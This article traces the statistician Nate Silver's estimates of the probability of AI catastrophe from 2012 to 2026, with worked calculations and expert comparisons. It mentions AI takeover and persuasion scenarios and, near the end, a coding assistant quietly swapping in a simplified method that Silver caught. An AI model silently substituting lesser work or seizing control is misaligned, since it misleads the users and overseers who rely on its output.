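# Nate Silver's estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe

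## What p(doom) means, and Silver's views on AI before his book (2012 to 2023)

Nate Silver is an American statistician and writer, best known for forecasting elections, who has also given rough estimates of the probability that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) ends in catastrophe. Others attribute a range of 2 to 20 percent to his book *On the Edge* (2024), and in January 2025 he told readers of his newsletter that his estimate was in line with an expert consensus of 5 to 10 percent. People who work on AI call such a figure a p(doom), short for "probability of doom." The term refers to a person's stated probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe, meaning either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential or of its control over its future. In practice people use the term more loosely, which makes Silver's numbers harder to interpret.

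People follow Silver's probabilities because of his record of forecasting elections. He founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight in 2008 and was its editor-in-chief until 2023, according to the notes to *Society is betting on AI and the outcomes aren’t looking good*, an episode of the Pushkin podcast he hosts with the writer Maria Konnikova. In the 2008 elections he called 49 of the 50 states and all 35 Senate races correctly. His models give each candidate a chance of winning, so readers can check the models' calibration over many races. If the models are well calibrated, candidates given a 70 percent chance should win about 70 percent of the time. Silver also plays poker, and he discussed how it overlaps with prediction and politics in *Nate Silver on Risk-takers, Politicians, and Poker Players (Ep. 219)*, an episode of the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast, Conversations with Tyler.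 He now publishes his forecasts and essays in a newsletter, Silver Bulletin.

### Where the term came from

The phrase "p(doom)" began in the late 2000s as an inside joke among rationalists, according to Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*. The rationalists are a loose community, centred on the website LessWrong, whose members like to state their beliefs as probabilities. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to use the phrase, in a LessWrong comment in May 2009. People often credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects AI to kill everyone, with coining it, but he regards the term as a nuisance. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces a thread in which he complains that he had spent two decades trying to stop people at parties from swapping invented dates for AI's arrival, only for them to start swapping p(doom)s instead.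 He would rather ask people for the least demanding policy they think would prevent extinction.

The term became widely known in 2023. OpenAI released its GPT-4 model that March, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern machine learning, began to warn of the dangers. Also in March, the blogger Scott Alexander collected estimates from people who took the risk seriously (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). They ranged from 2 percent for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to more than 90 percent for Yudkowsky, with the competitive forecaster Eli Lifland at 35 percent. Alexander marked one entry, 50 percent from the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky, as an answer to "a somewhat related question". Aaronson had reservations about how others repeated such numbers, and *On being wrong about AI* refers to the p(doom) he had recently expressed "in their understanding", meaning that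 of his critics among the rationalists. Compiling other people's estimates, including Silver's, carries the same risk of treating a remark as a forecast.

In May 2023 several hundred researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI deserved the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. In *AI #14*, part of his weekly survey of AI news, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signers. The statement contains no probability. Mowshowitz quotes the economist Garett Jones, who pointed out that halving even a small risk would count as "mitigating" it, the word used in the statement. Another commentator, George McGowan, thought the statement was the strongest wording that the most sceptical of the important signers would accept. Signing it therefore shows that someone takes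 the danger seriously, but gives almost no indication of whether their p(doom) is 1 percent or 50 percent.

### What a figure can leave unstated

Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, argues that the term harms discussion, chiefly because people who use it may be answering different questions. One person may mean the chance that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, and another the chance over 80 to 200 years. A third may mean the chance of death soon after the arrival of superintelligence (AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task), and may doubt that it will ever arrive. King's examples all concern death, but people also define doom differently. Some count only extinction, while others include a future in which people survive with no say over what happens to them.

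Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of superintelligence at 30 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2100. If it arrives, she sees a 10 percent chance of existential catastrophe, made up of 2 percentage points for extinction and 8 for a permanent loss of control. For simplicity, she assumes that any catastrophe would follow quickly, that the danger is the same whenever superintelligence arrives, and that weaker AI could not cause a catastrophe. All the answers below follow from her estimates, and she could give any of them as her p(doom).

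| What she takes the question to be | Calculation | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe, if superintelligence arrives | 2% + 8% | 10% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 60% × 10% | 6% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2050 | 30% × 10% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 60% × 2% | 1.2% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 30% × 2% | 0.6% |

The highest figure is more than sixteen times the lowest, and she has not changed her mind about anything.

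The first row is a conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened. The rows for 2050 and 2100 come from multiplying it by the probability that superintelligence arrives within the period. If A is that arrival and D is the disaster, then P(D) = P(A) × P(D given A), provided D cannot happen without A. A commenter under *Stop talking about p(doom)* on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed that people report the two factors separately, with artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental work) as A. This would at least show where two people disagree, since someone who thinks superintelligence is centuries away and someone who thinks it is near but easy to control can both arrive at 2 percent.

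Something similar happened in 2023 to Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on AI alignment. Alexander's list put his estimate at 10 to 20 percent, but within weeks newspapers were reporting 50 percent. In April, Christiano had published an estimate of about 50 percent that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put human extinction and a takeover by AI at about 20 percent each, with some overlap. The 50 percent also includes many bad outcomes that involve neither.

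A p(doom) can also be conditional on policy. Mowshowitz reports that Andrew Critch, who has worked on AI risk for over a decade, put his p(doom) at about 80 percent, and at more than 90 percent if there were no international effort to regulate AI. The overall figure averages over futures with and without such an effort, so his estimate with one must be below 80 percent, and below 70 if he thought the two futures equally likely. Readers easily lose track of such conditions. A commenter under *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* predicted that people would repeatedly quote answers to conditional questions and others would mistake them for forecasts of where the world is now heading. The gap between those two numbers varies from person to person.

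A person's p(doom) also depends on how much they have deferred to other people. In 2024 Hinton said his own impression of the risk was above 50 percent, but 10 to 20 percent once he allowed for the opinions of others. The lower figure already includes other experts' views, so treating it as an independent estimate when working out the consensus would count those views twice. Silver compared his 2025 figure with what experts think, so it may also partly reflect their views.

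A vague belief can usually be made precise by asking what odds the person would accept in a bet with clear terms. *How to define p(doom) and why it matters*, a post on LessWrong, explains that this doesn't work for an apocalypse, since money won by predicting the end of the world is worth nothing to the winner. Enrico Fermi joked about this problem in 1945. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* recalls that, just before the first nuclear test, he offered his fellow physicists a bet on whether the blast would set fire to the atmosphere, and if so whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. Hans Bethe had already calculated that such a fire was almost certainly impossible, but nobody has a comparable calculation for AI.

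There are also no past cases to count. The Cosmos Institute contrasts p(doom) with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 used parish death records to show that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. Anyone with the same records could repeat the calculation. Silver bases his election forecasts on polls and past results, and they can be checked against the vote on a known date. His p(doom) has no comparable data behind it and no set date for checking it, so his election record is evidence that he is careful with probability, but it cannot show that this estimate is well calibrated.

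### Silver on AI in 2012 and 2023

Long before he gave a p(doom), Silver was confident that machines would not take over. In 2012, shortly before he published *The Signal and the Noise*, a book about why predictions fail, he told Steve LeVine of the business news site Quartz that he would "be happy to lay a lot of money against that coming true." LeVine asked whether Silver's ideas contradicted those of Ray Kurzweil, a futurist who forecasts a "singularity", which LeVine described as an age when AI supersedes people as thinkers. Silver called the idea "probably wishful thinking" and said he did not expect a singularity of Kurzweil's kind. He said it was hard to program a computer to tie its shoes or fold a towel, which any six-year-old can do. Computers did well at chess, and mostly at weather forecasting, he said, because those tasks required a lot of calculation under fairly simple rules,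 but a fast program with poor instructions would still produce rubbish.

This remark should not be read as an early p(doom) of roughly zero, because it gives no number or date and does not mention catastrophe. Most of the interview was about forecasting, and LeVine uses the remark in the introduction to support the point that computers can churn through data but will not replace the judgement of an experienced forecaster. Kurzweil also looks forward to the singularity, so in betting against it Silver was rejecting a hope at least as much as a fear.

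In the formula above, Silver was denying A. Someone who is sure that machines will never outthink people will have a p(doom) near zero, whatever they believe would happen if machines did. Silver did not say in 2012 whether a superhuman AI would be dangerous. He may therefore have arrived at his later figures by changing his mind only about what AI can do, and not about how dangerous a superhuman AI would be.

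His reasons for denying A have not held up. He assumed that a program could be no better than the instructions people wrote for it, but the language models that caused the alarm of 2023 learn most of their abilities from data. One example in Mowshowitz's survey from that spring is Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 plays the video game Minecraft by writing small programs. When a program fails, the model receives the error message and revises the code. It saves the programs that work in a library to reuse later.

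Other parts of the interview have held up better and are useful for judging a p(doom). Silver warned against seeking precision where it isn't possible. He gave the example of credit rating agencies, which gave their top grade to bundles of mortgage debt before the financial crisis. That grade implied a default risk of about 0.1 percent, but about 30 percent of the bundles defaulted. He also worried about herding among pollsters. A pollster who is afraid of standing out may adjust a result towards everyone else's. When many do this, their errors no longer cancel out, so the average can be badly wrong while looking reliable. Estimates of AI risk could have the same problem, because the people who make them read one another's numbers, including in lists like Alexander's.

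No reliable copy has surfaced of anything Silver wrote on X about AI risk in 2023, including any posts about the March open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models or the May statement on extinction risk. The lack of copies is not evidence that he was silent.

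## The 2024 book: a range of 2 to 20 percent and the technological Richter scale

Silver's earliest known p(doom) comes from *On the Edge*, his 2024 book about gamblers, investors and other people who take calculated risks. That August, the physicist Sean Carroll asked him for his own number in the Mindscape podcast episode *Nate Silver on Prediction, Risk, and Rationality*. Silver repeated "the answer I gave in the book", 2 to 20 percent, so the range is his own estimate and not just a reader's summary of his interviewees' views. A few weeks later, Rob Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good. Wiblin twice gave 2 to 20 percent as Silver's view, and Silver did not correct him.

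Silver told Carroll that the answer was "kind of a punt". One of his two reasons for making the range so wide was that people define doom so differently. Work's New Age's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a blog post, quotes several definitions from the book's chapter on AI, "Termination". In the narrowest, every human dies along with all other life on Earth. In a much broader one, people survive but "a coalition of AI systems" makes the big decisions. Silver told Carroll that he found the death of all life pretty unlikely, but a future in which people lose control of their lives to computers "dangerously plausible".

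His other reason was that the experts disagree. He had spent three years talking to the smartest people he could find on the subject, and did not want to impose his own view on theirs. He put the consensus among them at 5 to 10 percent and "expanded" it to 2 to 20 percent.

Unlike a poll's margin of error, the range therefore reflects uncertainty about which question people are asking as well as uncertainty about the answer. Silver did not say how much each contributes. Reading 2 percent as his estimate for extinction and 20 percent as his estimate for a loss of control would be a guess, although his remarks to Carroll give it some support. He gave Carroll no date by which the catastrophe would have to happen.

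Silver's own instincts were more sceptical than the range suggests. He told Carroll that he might "shade down a little bit" if he were estimating again, but that as a Bayesian (someone who revises beliefs in proportion to new evidence) he had to defer somewhat to serious people who had thought about it for longer. Carroll put his own p(doom) at one in a thousand or less, at most a twentieth of Silver's lower figure, and thought people were getting "crazy big numbers" by extrapolating from very little data.

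### Why he deferred to the experts

Silver's habit of deferring comes partly from gambling. He told Carroll that even the best sports bettors respect the consensus betting lines because they are hard to beat. But betting lines are good because bettors make money by correcting bad ones, which nobody can do with a p(doom). Silver made a similar criticism of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people who work on AI risk. He told 80,000 Hours that effective altruists have less at stake than poker players when they are wrong, and so sometimes learn less about the limits of their models.

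He nevertheless trusted AI specialists over superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, when the two groups disagreed in a tournament he discusses in the book. When Wiblin expressed surprise, Silver explained that specialists usually know more about a subject but may forecast it badly because they are too close to it or have something to gain. He thought people who study AI risk were partly an exception, since many know the rationalists' work on cognitive bias and try to correct for it. Wiblin objected that some people become experts on AI risk because they already expect a disaster. Silver partly agreed, but said that engineers who build AI were fairly worried too.

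This defence is only partly convincing. People can know about a bias and still have it. Elsewhere in the interview, Silver said he worried about groupthink among people working on AI risk and wanted the field to bring in people with other backgrounds, such as anthropologists, linguists and religious believers. If the experts share a mistake, widening their range by a factor of about two may not cover it.

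In Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, the investor Peter McCluskey writes that Silver listened fairly carefully to Yudkowsky but decided he was too much of a "hedgehog". The term comes from an old saying that the fox knows many things and the hedgehog knows one big thing. The psychologist Philip Tetlock used it for experts who explain everything with a single theory, and found that they forecast worse than foxes. Silver prefers to draw on several less certain models of how AI could turn out, and McCluskey cites the views of the AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra as an example.

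He builds election models in the same way. When two reasonable versions of a model give very different answers, he told Wiblin, the forecaster almost certainly has to average them somehow. Suppose someone gives a weight of 10 percent to a theory on which AI catastrophe is 90 percent likely, and a weight of 90 percent to a theory on which it is 1 percent likely. The average is 9.9 percent. This invented example shows how a person can reject Yudkowsky's near-certainty and still end up with a p(doom) in the middle of Silver's range. Nine of the 9.9 percentage points come from the theory that this person thinks is probably wrong, so even a small change in its weight changes the average substantially.

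### The technological Richter scale

Late in the book, Silver introduces a "technological Richter scale" (TRS), which rates technologies from 1 to 10 by how much they change the world. Mowshowitz quotes Silver's definition of each level in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*. A 1 is like a half-formed thought in the shower, and a 2 might be a better way to brine chicken, known only to one family. By level 4, someone is paying for the invention, and a 5 is important within its category, as Cool Ranch Doritos are among snacks. The levels that matter for AI are above 5.

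| Magnitude | Meaning | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | On the short list for technology of the year | Post-it notes (6.0), the VCR (6.8 or 6.9) |
| 7 | One of the leading inventions of the decade | Credit cards (a low 7), social media (a high 7) |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century | Cars, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | One of the most important inventions of all time | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
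| 10 | The start of a new epoch for humanity and the planet | AI taking the dominant position from humans |

Silver borrowed two features from the earthquake scale that Charles Richter devised in 1935. The scale is logarithmic, so each step up multiplies the size of the event, and larger events are rarer. Silver writes that a magnitude 7 earthquake is ten times more powerful than a 6. More exactly, its seismic waves have ten times the amplitude, but it releases about 32 times the energy. The difference hardly affects his argument, since no instrument measures the impact of a technology.

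Silver told 80,000 Hours that a 7 on the scale comes about once a decade, an 8 once a century and a 9 once a millennium. If the pattern continued, a 10 would come about once in ten thousand years. That fits his description of a 10, since he dates the present epoch of human dominance to about twelve thousand years ago. Someone who knew only this pattern would give a 10 roughly a 1 percent chance of arriving in any given century. Anyone who thinks AI is much more likely than that to reach 10 must be relying on evidence about AI itself or believe that major inventions now come faster than they used to.

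People can also disagree about how to rate existing technologies. Silver puts blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, in the 7s and the microwave oven at 6. Mowshowitz thought this absurd and polled his Twitter followers, who rated blockchain well below various technologies in the 6s. He then rated it a low 6 at best. He also cited an estimate by Anthropic's model Claude that microwaves had saved people time worth $4.5 trillion, more than twice the $2 trillion market value of all cryptocurrencies.

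Silver sometimes rates technologies by what they could do rather than by what they have done so far. He gives nuclear weapons a 9 because they were the first invention that could destroy humanity, even though most people notice little effect from them in daily life. An enthusiast could likewise defend a high rating for blockchain by pointing to what it might do one day. Two people who rate AI differently may therefore disagree about its future, or only about whether ratings should count things it could do but may never do.

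### Even odds at magnitude 10

In the book, Silver also charts how good or bad the outcome might be if AI stops at each of the higher magnitudes. At 10, he expects an extreme result, with even odds of it being very good or very bad. The calculation below uses the chart to work out what his 2 to 20 percent would imply about the chance of AI reaching 10. The calculation is not Silver's, and he did not arrive at his range this way.

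Let P(10) be the probability that AI reaches magnitude 10, and suppose that every very bad outcome there counts as an existential catastrophe. Then

p(doom) = P(10) × 50% + the probability of a catastrophe at a lower magnitude.

If AI could cause an existential catastrophe only at magnitude 10, the last term would be zero, and a p(doom) of 2 to 20 percent would imply a 4 to 40 percent chance of reaching 10. Any risk at lower magnitudes would reduce that chance. If they contributed one percentage point to p(doom), for example, it would be 2 to 38 percent. In both cases, Silver's range is compatible with thinking that AI will probably never reach 10.

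Mowshowitz agrees that a 10 would be either very good or very bad, but thinks the odds of a good outcome are worse than even. He expects people would create things smarter than themselves, which would soon control the future. This could happen even if each AI did what its owner wanted, because people and companies that refused to hand decisions to their AIs would lose out to those that handed them over. He gives no figure for the chance of disaster at 10, but if it were 80 percent, a 4 to 40 percent chance of reaching 10 would produce a p(doom) of 3.2 to 32 percent. He is more optimistic than Silver about the lower levels. If AI stopped at 8, he would put the chance of an extraordinarily good result at 70 percent or more.

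He also doubts that AI could stop at 9, because an AI much more important than the internet would probably be able to build a superintelligence, or help people build one, which would make it a 10. McCluskey noticed that almost nobody else expects AI to end up between 8.5 and 9.5 over the next few decades either. Sceptics say it will be at most an 8 this century, and worriers say it will be more like a 10. McCluskey himself thinks it will pass 9.5 in a decade or so.

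If they are right, a middling estimate of P(10) can hide a sharp disagreement. If three-quarters of a group think there is almost no chance of a 10 and the rest are almost sure of one, the average is about 25 percent, which nobody in the group believes. Mowshowitz, in *Book Review*, praises the scale for making this disagreement clear, because many people who seem to disagree about whether powerful AI would be safe really disagree about how powerful it will become, which is a disagreement about P(A) more than about P(D given A).

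Silver's definition of a 10 means the scale separates these two probabilities less cleanly than it seems to. One of his examples is AI taking humanity's dominant position, which many people would already count as doom. But he also includes other forms of "technological singularity", so AI could reach 10 without taking over. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* uses "Richter 10.0 AI" in this more neutral sense, for a world where AI and robots can do practically anything people can, and materials science and manufacturing have also advanced. The even odds make more sense on this reading, because if a 10 meant only that AI had taken control, the chance of disaster would be 100 percent on the broadest definition of doom.

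### Harms that might not need a 10

Silver also worried about futures that don't require AI to surpass people at everything. He described one to 80,000 Hours as "hyper-commodified casino capitalism". Companies would know so much about each customer that they could charge everyone the most they were willing to pay. Today, someone who would pay $900 for a flight from New York to London but finds a ticket for $500 keeps the $400 difference, which economists call consumer surplus. In Silver's dystopia, the airline's algorithm would charge them $900. Software would also nudge people into choices that were only nominally free. People with a good feel for what the AIs were doing could still benefit, but everyone else would be taken advantage of.

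Gambling companies already do some of this. Silver complained on Conversations with Tyler that American betting sites restrict the bets of customers who are likely to win and try to get as much money as possible from heavy losers. Six or seven of the nine retail betting sites in New York had limited him.

He called casino capitalism "not existential, but catastrophic", so it should not count towards his p(doom). He said some people do include a second future in theirs, in which AIs and a few chief executives might make 90 percent of the world's decisions while everyone else played good video games and had some nominal freedom. AI might not have to reach 10 on the scale for this to happen, since people could gradually hand over decisions to systems that were merely cheap and competent. If such a future counts as doom, its probability belongs in the last term of the formula above.

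### Plateaus, and the case against stopping

Silver told Conversations with Tyler in July 2024 that, in the six months since the book had gone to the printer, he had become less convinced that superintelligence was inevitable. He found it plausible that AI would level off at about the abilities of a very smart human generalist. He also thought that language models might reveal more about the mathematical structure of language than about intelligence. Tyler Cowen guessed that AI would match superforecasters in three or four years, or perhaps two, while Silver guessed it would take 15 or 20.

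By September he thought a fast takeoff, in which AI goes quickly from roughly human to far superhuman ability, was "quite a bit less likely". He told Wiblin that developers needed more and more computing power for each advance, and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was seeking $7 trillion worth of chips. Developers had also trained their models on text written by people. Silver thought this might bring a model close to human ability, but he did not think one could simply extend the trend to superhuman ability, which might take much longer. These are reasons to lower P(10), but not to think a 10 would be any safer. AI progress has not levelled off in the two years since, which weakens the case for lowering his estimate slightly.

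Silver did not think a risk of 2 to 20 percent was reason enough to stop developing AI. He argues in the book that it would be selfish for rich countries to stop it for decades. He told Wiblin that people in a country like Norway already live well and might reasonably want to preserve what they have, and that if everyone lived like that, he might agree that the priority was to make such a life sustainable. But most of the world is far poorer, and he did not think wealthy Westerners had the right to "close the gate" on a technology that could make other people richer. He also worried about stagnation without AI, because growth in world GDP peaked around the 1970s and falling birth rates will leave fewer workers to support the old. Mowshowitz found his overall position reasonable but incomplete, and complained that the book's discussion of existential risk felt "abrupt and cut off" while Silver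 gave plenty of space to stagnation.

The argument from selfishness supports developing AI eventually more than it supports developing it quickly. Poor people may have more to gain from AI, but they would die in an extinction like everyone else. Wiblin added that voters in the United States and a few officials in China can influence how much risk AI companies take, but people in poor countries such as Nigeria who would prefer to wait can do almost nothing about it.

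Silver had raised a similar problem of consent with Carroll, using the first nuclear test as his example. He said Fermi and other physicists had feared a chance of perhaps 1 in 1,000 that the test would destroy all life on Earth. He thought the risk was justifiable during the war and that the government had at least some public consent to take it. He was not sure he would want Silicon Valley to develop nuclear weapons. His range for AI is 20 to 200 times the risk he attributed to that test, although it also covers outcomes short of the death of all life.

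Silver's main reason for going ahead with AI was that people could still change their minds. In the book he considers whether he would "permanently and irrevocably" stop AI if he could, and decides that he would not. He told Wiblin it was key to his argument that he would get another chance to stop it in ten years. By then people would know more about the danger and would have had the benefits in the meantime. This argument works only if AI stays controllable for those ten years, so it depends heavily on his doubts about a fast takeoff.

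## Silver's statements in 2025 and 2026

Silver doubted that AI would take off quickly, but he still took it seriously. On 27 January 2025 he published "It's time to come to grips with AI" in Silver Bulletin, a post he later counted among his better work of the year in *The Silver Bulletin Year in Review*. He aimed it at the political left. Many on the left then saw language models as useless chatbots that made things up, he recalled in *Why does everyone hate data centers?* (2026). He thought they underrated the tools and were missing a chance to make their usual case against oligarchs and corporations.

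The 5 to 10 percent figure comes from this post, where Silver gives it as the expert consensus and calls his own estimate "well in line" with it. His own estimate could be anywhere in that range, or perhaps slightly outside it. Wikipedia's table of p(doom) values reports the sentence as "Nate Silver, 5–10%", which attributes the experts' range to him.

Silver probably hadn't become much surer in the few months between the book's range of 2 to 20 percent and that entry's 5 to 10 percent, since the wider range was his own expansion of the same consensus. The two ranges also have nearly the same geometric mean, a sensible midpoint when the top of a range is several times the bottom. It is about 6 percent for 2 to 20 and about 7 percent for 5 to 10.

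In the January post, Silver also counts as doom both the destruction of civilisation and a dystopia caused by misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend). This is broader than extinction, but it leaves out bad futures in which the AIs do exactly what their owners want, such as Silver's casino capitalism and Mowshowitz's scenario of people handing over their decisions under competitive pressure. Someone who counts those futures as doom should expect to give a higher probability than Silver, even if they agree with him about everything else.

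He also sorted possible futures into four categories, according to whether AI turns out to be transformative and whether its effects are good or bad. His p(doom) falls within the transformative and bad category but may not account for all of it, since AI could make the world much worse without causing a catastrophe. Silver thought that something like the Industrial Revolution might be the default. The transition would not necessarily be calm, and he has since pointed out that the American and French Revolutions accompanied the industrial one.

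### Politics and the AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. Silver had given feedback on a draft. He and Konnikova discussed the report in *Will AI Radically Change the World by 2027?* (2025), an episode of their podcast Risky Business, including how easily a rogue AI could mislead people, how the rivalry between the United States and China might affect events, and what he saw as the report's central flaw.

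In Silver Bulletin in the summer of 2026, Silver told Jasmine Sun, an independent journalist who covers AI, that AI 2027 downplayed politics far too much, though he credited it with assuming that its stand-in for OpenAI would become very unpopular. He argued that politics could not carry on as usual if AI quickly replaced all human labour. He did not know whether the result would be literal revolutions or whether the scenario was politically impossible, in which case something must be wrong with the forecast.

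The difference matters a great deal for p(doom). If voters and governments would stop AI before it replaced everyone, superintelligence is less likely to arrive, and P(A) in the earlier formula should fall. If they would fail to stop it and revolutions followed, superintelligence would arrive during political chaos, when governments would be least able to control it, which is a reason to raise P(D given A).

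Sun had just spent about ten days in Wisconsin and Michigan talking to opponents of data centres, and she doubted that they could stop AI. Moratoriums generally apply to new construction, and a data centre takes around four years to come online. Many people in the industry expect a takeoff sooner than that, so they think the data centres already under construction will be enough. Sun still expected the opposition to slow AI down, and thought companies might respond to a shortage of computing power by keeping their best models for themselves.

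### Even odds that AI astonishes us

Silver gave his most explicit estimate of how far AI will go in ChinaTalk's *Nate Silver on AI, Politics, and Power*, an interview from the summer of 2025. The host, Jordan Schneider, had asked which parts of a president's job AI would automate first. Silver said he did not take it for granted that anyone would achieve superhuman general intelligence, and then divided the future roughly into three:

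- a 25 percent chance that AI "just blows our socks off" on a relatively short timeline;
- a 25 percent chance that it does so later, over one to three decades;
- a 50 percent chance that it becomes more important than the internet or the car, but does not fundamentally reshape human dynamics across a broad range of fields.

Silver rates both the internet and the car at 8 on the technological Richter scale, so the last of these futures seems to lie between a high 8 and a 9. McCluskey noticed that almost nobody else expects AI to end up in that range. Silver did not include a future in which AI ranks below the internet.

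These numbers are hard to reconcile with his p(doom). Suppose AI that blows our socks off is a 10 on the scale. Its total probability is 50 percent, and the book gives even odds of a very good or very bad outcome at 10. If every very bad outcome is an existential catastrophe, p(doom) is 25 percent before adding any risk from weaker AI. That is above his 2 to 20 percent range and at least two and a half times the expert consensus he said he was in line with. The table compares this reading with four others. Silver did not make these calculations, and the 30 and 15 percent figures are only examples.

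| How to read Silver's numbers | Calculation | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| Astonishing AI is always a 10, and every very bad outcome is existential | 50% × 50% | 25% |
| Only 30% of astonishing AI reaches 10 | 50% × 30% × 50% | 7.5% |
| Only 30% of very bad outcomes are existential | 50% × 50% × 30% | 7.5% |
| The chance of catastrophe at 10 is 15%, not 50% | 50% × 15% | 7.5% |
| p(doom) covers only AI that arrives soon | 25% × 50% | 12.5% |

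Silver's remarks best support the second reading. He was talking about whether AI would reshape areas such as politics and international relations, which it could do without starting a new epoch for the planet. The third is also plausible, because he had called casino capitalism catastrophic but not existential. The fourth would mean he had abandoned the even odds in his book, and he gave no sign of that. Limiting p(doom) to the near future helps less, since 12.5 percent fits the wider range but is still above 10.

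He may also never have meant the numbers to fit together. He introduced the split into quarters during an interview by saying "I'd bucket it roughly", so he probably wasn't working from a model. Still, the split suggests that he thought transformative AI was quite likely. If his p(doom) was about 7 percent, most of his optimism must have come from thinking that very powerful AI would probably not end in catastrophe.

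Silver was this optimistic partly because he doubted that AI could become super-persuasive, which is one way it could take control without force. He told ChinaTalk that people adapt, so a fundraising email that works well at first stops working once they have seen it 50 or 100 times. This is a good argument about mass messages, but a weaker one about an AI that could tailor its approach to one official or engineer at a time. Silver worried instead that people would treat AIs as oracles, and noted that ChatGPT had already encouraged some users to think they had discovered new laws of physics.

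That August he also returned to Tyler Cowen's podcast, Conversations with Tyler. In the episode *Nate Silver on Life's Mixed Strategies*, he predicted that superforecasters would keep outperforming AI for the next decade. As in 2024, he expected AI to progress slowly at the kind of work he knows best.

### Two changes to his estimate

In November 2025 Silver and Konnikova interviewed Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. According to Pushkin's episode notes, Soares is so convinced of the book's argument that he wants a complete stop to AI development. Silver told him that longer timelines had slightly lowered his own estimate, while the culture and politics of Silicon Valley had raised it.

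A delay lowers any p(doom) that has a deadline, but Silver's has no known deadline. A delay should affect his estimate only if people use the extra time to make AI safer, or if slow progress suggests that superintelligence may never come. The second change concerns how AI developers would behave, so it affects P(D given A). Silver had complained to ChinaTalk that AI companies talked a lot about superintelligence but put little effort into forecasting how achieving it would change the whole world.

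The first change lowers his estimate and the second raises it, so the overall figure may hardly have moved. Because the two depend on different evidence, faster progress would reverse the first without affecting the second, and his p(doom) ought then to rise above its level before either change.

### Silver in 2026

Early in 2026, in a post called "The singularity won't be gentle", Silver declined to state his priors on a singularity, meaning how probable he thought one was before taking new evidence into account. So readers cannot tell whether he still thought there was an even chance that AI would astonish us.

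In his conversation with Sun that summer, Silver said that, to outsiders, the industry seemed to be arguing that there was a 10 percent chance of destroying the world but that people should trust the companies because the benefits could be enormous. He later called this a "90-10 gamble", with utopia as the other outcome. The 10 percent figure is not his own p(doom), though it could easily be mistaken for it, as the experts' range was on Wikipedia.

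Silver was scathing about the idea of risking catastrophe for utopia. In terms of expected value, a 10 percent risk of catastrophe is worth taking if utopia would improve on the present by more than a ninth of what the catastrophe would destroy. Sun said she had heard people in San Francisco reason that a 50 percent chance of living forever outweighs a 20 percent chance that everyone dies. Silver replied that he did not want their utopia, in which nobody has to work again. He liked being able to feed an error log to ChatGPT at two in the morning and get to bed sooner. To someone who sees no gain in utopia, even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe is not worth taking to reach it. In 2024 he had defended AI largely for what it could do for poor countries, a benefit that might not require superintelligence.

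By then he had spent about 700 hours since March working on his sports and election models with Claude and ChatGPT as coding assistants, and he estimated that they made the work 30 percent faster. He also had to check their work. Claude had helped him write code that calculated the exact probability of every possible score in past football matches, but it substituted a simplified method for future World Cup games. Silver caught this before the forecast went live. This was a small example of an AI failing to do what its user intended, though Silver suspected that the model might just have been saving computing power.

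In October, Newsweek's *Nate Silver’s midterm predictions on "end of the Trump era" and AI* (2026) reported that Silver had said on Ezra Klein's podcast that the midterm elections would be an early test of voters' attitudes to AI. On 24 November, Silver (2026) announced his post "AI is moving way too fast" and quoted a passage in which he called the situation "increasingly unhinged". It seemed insane to him that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were racing towards "recursive superintelligence", meaning AI that improves itself, without a confident plan to control it.

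Info Data's *Perché a Nate Silver l’AI sembra già troppo veloce* (2026) summarises the post for Italian readers. In September 2025 Silver had found coding assistants useful only occasionally, but by November 2026 some three-day tasks took him three hours. His staff of four had launched or substantially updated four forecasting models in six months. With eight-hour days, going from three days to three hours is an eightfold speed-up. If about a quarter of the work goes eight times faster and the rest goes no faster, the whole job goes about 30 percent faster, which matches the figure he had given in the summer.

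Neither Silver's announcement nor Info Data's summary contains a new probability. The complaint that companies have no confident plan for control is a reason to think P(D given A) is high, and the complaint about speed suggests that he expects less time than he did in 2025. Both point to a higher p(doom), but he could have written the same words with an estimate of 7 percent, since even that chance of losing civilisation is enough to make a race look insane.

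### How fast AI has moved since

Silver lowered his estimate in 2025 because he expected AI to take longer, but progress since then has been fast. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

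Careful forecasters underestimated this. *AI 157 Burn the Boats*, a news roundup from early 2026, reports that the forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra had predicted that horizons would not reach 24 hours until the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 had already scored 14.5 hours. The measurement was noisy, but one more doubling would have passed her figure months early.

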